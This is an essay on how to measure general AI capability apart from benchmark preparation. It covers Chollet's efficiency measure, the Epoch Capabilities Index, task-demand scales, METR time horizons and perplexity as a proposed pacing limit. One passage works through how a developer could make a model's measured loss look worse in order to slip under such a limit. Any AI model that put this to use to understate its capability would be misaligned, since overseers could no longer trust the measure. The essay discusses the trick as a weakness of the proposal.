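Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, compared two students of competitive programming in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second will have the better career. Sutskever argued that today's models are "much more like the first student, but even more", because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then create more.

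He offered this to explain why models did well on hard tests but still made baffling mistakes, such as introducing a new bug while fixing another and then bringing back the first. He has little evidence for it. He remembers a fellow student with what he calls the "it" factor, and he has heard that AI companies have teams producing new training environments. He thinks those teams take inspiration from public tests, perhaps without meaning to.

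When two candidates get the same score, the one who needed far less preparation probably has more general ability. Model A and Model B tied on Three.js, but Model A had much less practice, so by the same reasoning it probably has more general ability.

The second student was more talented from the start, so the better career may have nothing to do with the shorter practice, and the analogy does not show that practice fails to transfer. Testing that would require comparing the first student with an equally talented one who spent the 10,000 hours differently. The transfer experiments make that comparison with copies of the same model, and their results are more mixed than the analogy suggests. Xi and colleagues' models resemble the first student, but Kimi, after its 1,700 tasks, does not.

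Another difficulty, Patel said, is that the second student may have had plenty of relevant practice before the 100 hours began, and that pretraining might give a model something similar. Sutskever replied that pretraining has no close human counterpart.

### Efficient learning or broad competence?

François Chollet gave a more exact form of the idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill at a task, he argued, is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence is how efficiently a system turns limited experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, his measure looks like this:

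intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

This measure counts only tasks on which the system reaches a sufficient level of skill. It rates a model that needs 5,000 scenes to master Three.js lower than one that gets equally far with 50, if both started with the same knowledge. The measure is hard to apply to commercial models, because outsiders don't know what knowledge the models started with or how much training they had on the task.

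Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop intelligence from evaluation and measure generality, which they define as expected performance:

generality of model M = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the range of tasks that matter, weighted by how often they come up. The formula doesn't depend on how the model acquired its skill, so a model trained on every task in Q would be general.

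They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares a robot for handball and badminton only, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and finds that they place conflicting demands on the design. The third optimises for all three and succeeds. Because this robot has practised every sport it is judged on, the example shows that broad training can produce broad ability, but not whether the robot could play a sport it hasn't practised, such as tennis.

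Dhar and colleagues draw on the theory of multitask learning to argue that, for new tasks, training on n related tasks tightens the limit on a model's error by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks would tighten it tenfold. This guarantee covers new tasks drawn from the same range as the training tasks. It offers little assurance about kinds of tasks outside that range, which are the ones that worry Chollet.

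They also want a measure of reliability, since two models with the same average can fail on different tasks. They propose 1/S, where S is the spread of a model's successes across levels of difficulty. This measure makes sense only alongside the average. If a model solves every task up to difficulty H and none beyond, their formula gives S² = H³/12, so a model that stops at difficulty 4 gets one-eighth the generality of a model that stops at difficulty 1, even though it solves harder tasks.

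### Observations that would separate the two views

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because people keep inventing new tasks. If Q includes new tasks, a model with high generality must handle tasks that nobody prepared it for, as Chollet would also want. The remaining factual question is whether training on enough kinds of task makes new kinds easy.

An experiment could answer this question by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total amount of training, and testing each copy on kinds that none had seen. If scores on the new kinds rise towards those on familiar ones as the number of training kinds increases, developers can improve general capability by training on a wider range of tasks. If they stay flat, developers have to train each skill separately. Xi and colleagues found that training in a mixture of environments gave good results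 overall, but five environments are far too few to show such a trend.

The other measure is how quickly a model learns. In this invented example, two models both average 80 on 40 familiar kinds of task. Model G's developer trained it on all 40, and Model H's developer trained it on only ten.

| Practice examples of a new task | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 50 |
| 10 | 45 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 80 |

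The models score the same on the familiar tasks by Dhar and colleagues' measure. H scores higher by Chollet's, and the first two rows show why this matters to someone with unusual work and few examples. If G had matched H in every row, Chollet could still call H more intelligent because it needed less training, but the difference wouldn't matter to a user.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles (unrelated to the ARC science test) to measure this kind of learning. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares changed by a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, requires a model to discover the rules of an unfamiliar grid world by acting in it.

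Dhar and colleagues object that scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI don't predict which models people prefer on LMArena, or which do well on several practical tests. The LMArena result is weak evidence against ARC-AGI, because developers can tune models to please LMArena's voters, as Meta did with Llama 4. The failure to predict results on practical tests is more serious for anyone who wants to use ARC-AGI to choose a model.

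Preparation can also raise scores on ARC-AGI-3, which was one of Tang and colleagues' 28 training benchmarks. Their system's score on it rose from 41.0 after the first round of harness improvement to 53.6 after the fourth, while the Claude model stayed the same. By Chollet's reasoning, the added software counts as built-in knowledge, so the higher score does not necessarily mean more intelligence.

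The same study gives a rough measure of learning speed. With the original harness, notes from five practice attempts raised the average score on the 18 unseen benchmarks by 11 points. But some of those benchmarks are well-known games, such as NetHack and Hanabi, that were surely described in Claude's training data, so they were new only to the harness. Five attempts at games invented for the test would measure learning speed better.

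Researchers could test this for Three.js with the 5,045 examples that the 3DCodeFactory team released. They would train one copy of a model on these scenes and another on an equal amount of varied programming with no graphics. They would then give both copies and the original model three tasks: repairing a database, building a spreadsheet and writing a program in an unfamiliar language. They would also record how many examples each model needed to learn a new library. If the copy trained on scenes did about as well as the one trained on varied work, Three.js practice would count, in part, as general training. If it did no better than the original, the higher Three.js score would mean that the model had improved only at Three.js.

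## Can general capability be estimated from many benchmarks at once?

Outsiders, who usually can't retrain a commercial model to see how far its skills transfer, can collect its published scores on dozens of benchmarks and look for what those scores have in common. If the developer has prepared for only one or two of the benchmarks, combining the scores should reduce how much that preparation affects the overall estimate.

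Combining benchmarks into one estimate of general capability makes sense only if they broadly agree. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks correlate more strongly when their results span a long period. The correlation is probably weaker among the leading models of a single month.

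### Extracting a common factor

Principal component analysis, which Zhang and colleagues used in their train-before-test study, reduces a table of scores to a few weighted sums:

component = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ, with w₁² + w₂² + … + wₚ² = 1

Here z₁ is how far a model's score on the first benchmark is from the average, and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The method picks the weights that make the models' sums vary as much as possible. It picks the second component's weights the same way, using the variation that the first component doesn't explain.

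In the simplest case, all p benchmarks have the same spread of scores and every pair has the same correlation r. The first component then weights them equally and accounts for a share (1 + (p − 1)r) / p of the variation. With 20 benchmarks, that share is 5% if the scores are unrelated and about 53% if r is 0.5. A large first component therefore means that scores move together, but it doesn't explain why they do.

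Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so a model that ranks high on it tends to do well across these benchmarks.

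### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, and real tables of benchmark scores are mostly empty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), copes with the gaps by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark along with the ability of every model:

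expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, which is the same on every benchmark. D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the same for every model. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. Each benchmark also has its own slope, α. If its tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores climb quickly from near zero to near 100% as ability rises.

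The fitting program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimise the sum of the squared differences between observed and expected scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty does not change the predictions, and neither does halving them all and doubling every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, Winogrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

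An invented example shows how this links models that share few tests. Model P scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a harder one. Model Q scores 73% on the harder one, and nobody has tested it on the easy one. If both slopes are 1, a score of 50% means ability equals difficulty, and a score of 73% means ability exceeds difficulty by about 1. P's scores therefore put the harder benchmark's difficulty about 1 above the easy one's. Q's ability is about 1 above the harder benchmark's difficulty, so it is about 2 above the easy one's, and Q's expected score on the easy benchmark is 88%.

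The index now draws on 41 benchmarks and includes any model with results on at least four. Its scores are imprecise enough that the intervals for different models can overlap. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 scores 158 with an interval from 155 to 166, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scores 152 with an interval from 148 to 159. Google DeepMind, which makes some of the models in the index, funded the original paper, and two of its researchers helped write it.

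### What a residual can reveal

A residual is a model's observed score minus its expected score. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and a model's ability is 0.5 above the benchmark's difficulty. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. If the model scores 80%, the residual is 18 percentage points.

It is better to measure the excess in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because in those units the expected score is a straight-line function of ability:

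ln(0.80 / 0.20) − 0.50 = 1.39 − 0.50 = 0.89

Percentage points can hide an excess near the top of the scale. The same 0.89 would raise an expected 90% only to 96%.

How surprising a residual of 0.89 is depends on the number of questions in the test. On a 200-question test, it is about six standard errors, which is far too large to be explained by chance. On a 30-question test, it is about 2.4 standard errors. If all 1,324 scores came from tests that short, chance alone would produce more than 20 residuals at least as large.

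Preparation for the benchmark could cause a large residual, but so could several innocent factors. The developer may have used a better scaffold than others did, since many of the scores in the collection come from outside sources with different set-ups. The curve may fit badly. For example, guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives a score of 25%, while the formula allows scores to fall to zero. The other tests may have underestimated the model's ability, or the model may simply be good at that subject.

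Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than expected, while Gemini models scored higher than expected. The researchers call this weak evidence that the developers concentrate on different skills. Remembered fixes could also explain the SWE-bench result, so it is useful to check whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scores higher than expected on related tests.

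Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) combines software benchmarks into a separate index and finds that Claude models exceed their general score on it in most generations, including recent ones. Because the index covers several benchmarks, a leak from one test is a less likely explanation. The result looks more like specialised competence, though preparation for several software tests at once could also produce it. The shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

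### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI found a similar pattern in the second component of its 2025 analysis. The largest positive weights were on tests in which a model operates a computer, does office work in a simulated company or plays the factory-building game Factorio. The largest negative weights were on tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-ranked models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

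To check which components were real, Epoch AI compared them with the components of random data in a table of the same shape. The first component was far larger than any from the random data. The second was only "borderline significant", and the rest looked like noise. Epoch AI had also filled gaps in its table with estimates based on the five most similar models, which could strengthen such patterns.

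The analysis then gives two possible reasons why one component explains so much. In what it calls a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work, but developers work on every one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

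Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments also supports the contingent world, though those environments might improve models broadly too. Transfer experiments are a more direct test.

### When developers prepare for every test

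The main objection to treating the common factor as general capability is that developers may train for all the well-known benchmarks. If they do, the factor partly measures how thoroughly they trained for them.

A little algebra shows why residuals can't reveal this. Suppose a model has results on k benchmarks, all with a slope of 1 and equal weight, and preparation adds δ log-odds units to its results on j of them. The estimated ability is roughly an average, so it rises by jδ / k. That leaves a residual of δ(1 − j/k) on each of the prepared tests. With ten benchmarks and a δ of 1:

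| Benchmarks prepared for | Rise in estimated ability | Residual on those benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

Pooling benchmarks works well when a developer prepares for only one test, because the index barely moves and that test shows a large residual. If the developer prepares for all ten, the whole effect of the preparation is counted as ability, and no residual is left to raise suspicion.

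If every developer prepares equally, the benchmarks look easier for everyone, so comparisons between their current models stay fair but comparisons over time do not. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If developers prepared newer models more, part of that rise is not general improvement.

Epoch AI accepts that the index can overestimate some models for this reason, and suspects open-weight models in particular. Its figures are consistent with that suspicion. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the ECI. In the earlier comparison, they trailed by about as much on public benchmarks but by at least twice as much on private ones, so the ECI gap is closer to the public-benchmark gap. However, the two comparisons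 cover different periods and use different methods, and some of the difference may come from the subjects of the tests.

Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether the common factor predicts the results on it. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. New benchmarks also attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, so the well-known ones are a biased sample.

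### Rating what each task demands

One way to make "unusual" more precise is to describe the tasks themselves instead of inferring their difficulty from models' scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating how much of a particular ability or kind of knowledge a question requires, or how hard it is in other ways. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or above.

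In a classic psychology question, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and checked that its ratings agreed with people's.

To measure a model, the researchers give it the rated questions and plot its success against the level of each demand. Each curve gives an estimate of one ability. They can then compare these estimates with the demands of a new task to predict whether the model will succeed. If a model's four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the model should fail, because its second ability is 2 and the task requires 4.

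To predict whether a model would succeed on individual questions, the researchers trained a small statistical program on the ratings and on the model's past successes and failures. Across 15 language models, this program predicted success better than programs that used the question's text. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data.

A model's ability score on these scales doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison, as an ECI score does. The results also suggest that a single score leaves out a lot. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while models that reason at length did better in logic, quantitative reasoning and, to the researchers' surprise, social understanding.

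Atypicality, one of two scales that bear directly on preparation, measures how unusual a question is, on the assumption that models have seen common questions, or similar ones, in training. If a model's success drops sharply as atypicality rises and the other demands stay the same, the model is probably relying on familiarity. But a rater can only judge how unusual a question is in general, and can't know what a developer has privately trained its model on.

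The other scale, volume, measures how much a task includes. Ten easy sums scored as a single item are harder to get right than one sum, although none of them needs more mathematical skill. A Three.js hall of mirrors with all its required parts would rate high on volume, and a model that had every ability it needed could still fail through small mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested models of the o1 generation on questions, so their results don't show how well the predictions work for long projects by current agents.

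### New tasks and unsolved problems

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks that skilled people have also attempted. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes those people.

Ho and colleagues checked whether their pooled estimate of ability predicts this horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The estimate explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85), compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. Pooling therefore seems to remove much of the effect of individual tests' quirks. However, the correlation makes the estimate look better than it is, because both measures rise with a model's release date and METR's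 tasks are mostly about software, which developers also train for.

By early 2026, METR needed harder tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a wide interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had solved nearly all of METR's existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on new, longer tasks. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours when the answers are checkable, and horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

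Progress continued on these new tasks, though it should have stalled if earlier gains had come mainly from practising particular benchmarks. But the new tasks may still be of a familiar kind. Someone who has practised on thousands of software projects is well prepared for the next one, even if nobody has seen it before.

METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

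Weak results on the judgement tasks are consistent with a common factor weighted towards skills that developers can train with automatic marking. But the results could also be weak just because good evaluations are hard to design. To distinguish these explanations, METR could check whether the models with the highest ECI scores also do best on the judgement tasks. This check wouldn't work on a task that every model fails.

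Unsolved mathematical problems are a purer test in one respect, because a model can't have memorised their solutions. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI says one of its models has started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Models cannot produce new results of this kind by recalling benchmark answers, but targeted training can explain some of them, since mathematics is among the skills developers train for most. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of capability, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. It noted that AI companies have explicitly targeted both because a computer can easily check the answers, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

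Such results are strong evidence that high mathematics scores reflect more than preparation for tests. They show that heavy training in one field can produce a capability that extends far beyond the training problems. They are much weaker evidence that the same models have improved equally at tasks with no clear right answer.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Another way round the objection is to use no tasks at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing models by how well they predict text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from this one skill. The measure is

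log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)]

Log-perplexity is the quantity that pretraining is designed to reduce, averaged over N tokens of text that the model has not seen. Researchers also call it pretraining loss, and lower values are better. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

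Overfeed.news lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who also hopes for an agreement on common limits and thinks it would help ensure safety and control.

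On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki's post. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on it. Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Developers can change the measured loss through how they train a model or format the test. A limit based on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

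oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the reply, gives figures that illustrate the first point. The last column is Anthropic's capability index, whose values are close to Epoch AI's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this difference largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are nearly three years apart. Those two models score 126 and 154 on the ECI.

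A developer under a limit on pre-training perplexity would want its loss to look worse than it is, the reverse of the usual incentive with benchmarks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity as soon as a Z appears in the text, but it could be extremely capable.

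Subtler versions would also work. Suppose a token makes up 1% of the test text, and a developer trains its model to give that token a probability of one in a million instead of one half. This adds 0.01 × ln(500,000), or about 0.13, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then appear to have a loss of 0.89, close to GPT-4's. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks of this kind, and support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

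Comparing developers is even harder. They measure loss with their own software, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. Developers also split text into tokens differently. Larsen and colleagues reply that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of models' progress is not reflected in their loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, ECI scores rose over time about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (interval 35% to 75%). The estimate was similar whether he measured perplexity on code or on web text. He is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models.

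That remainder includes whatever real ability reinforcement learning adds and any preparation for the benchmarks in the index. Epoch AI suspects this preparation is heaviest among open-weight models. Perplexity can't separate the two. Telling them apart would require testing pairs of models with the same perplexity but different ECI scores on work for which neither developer had prepared.
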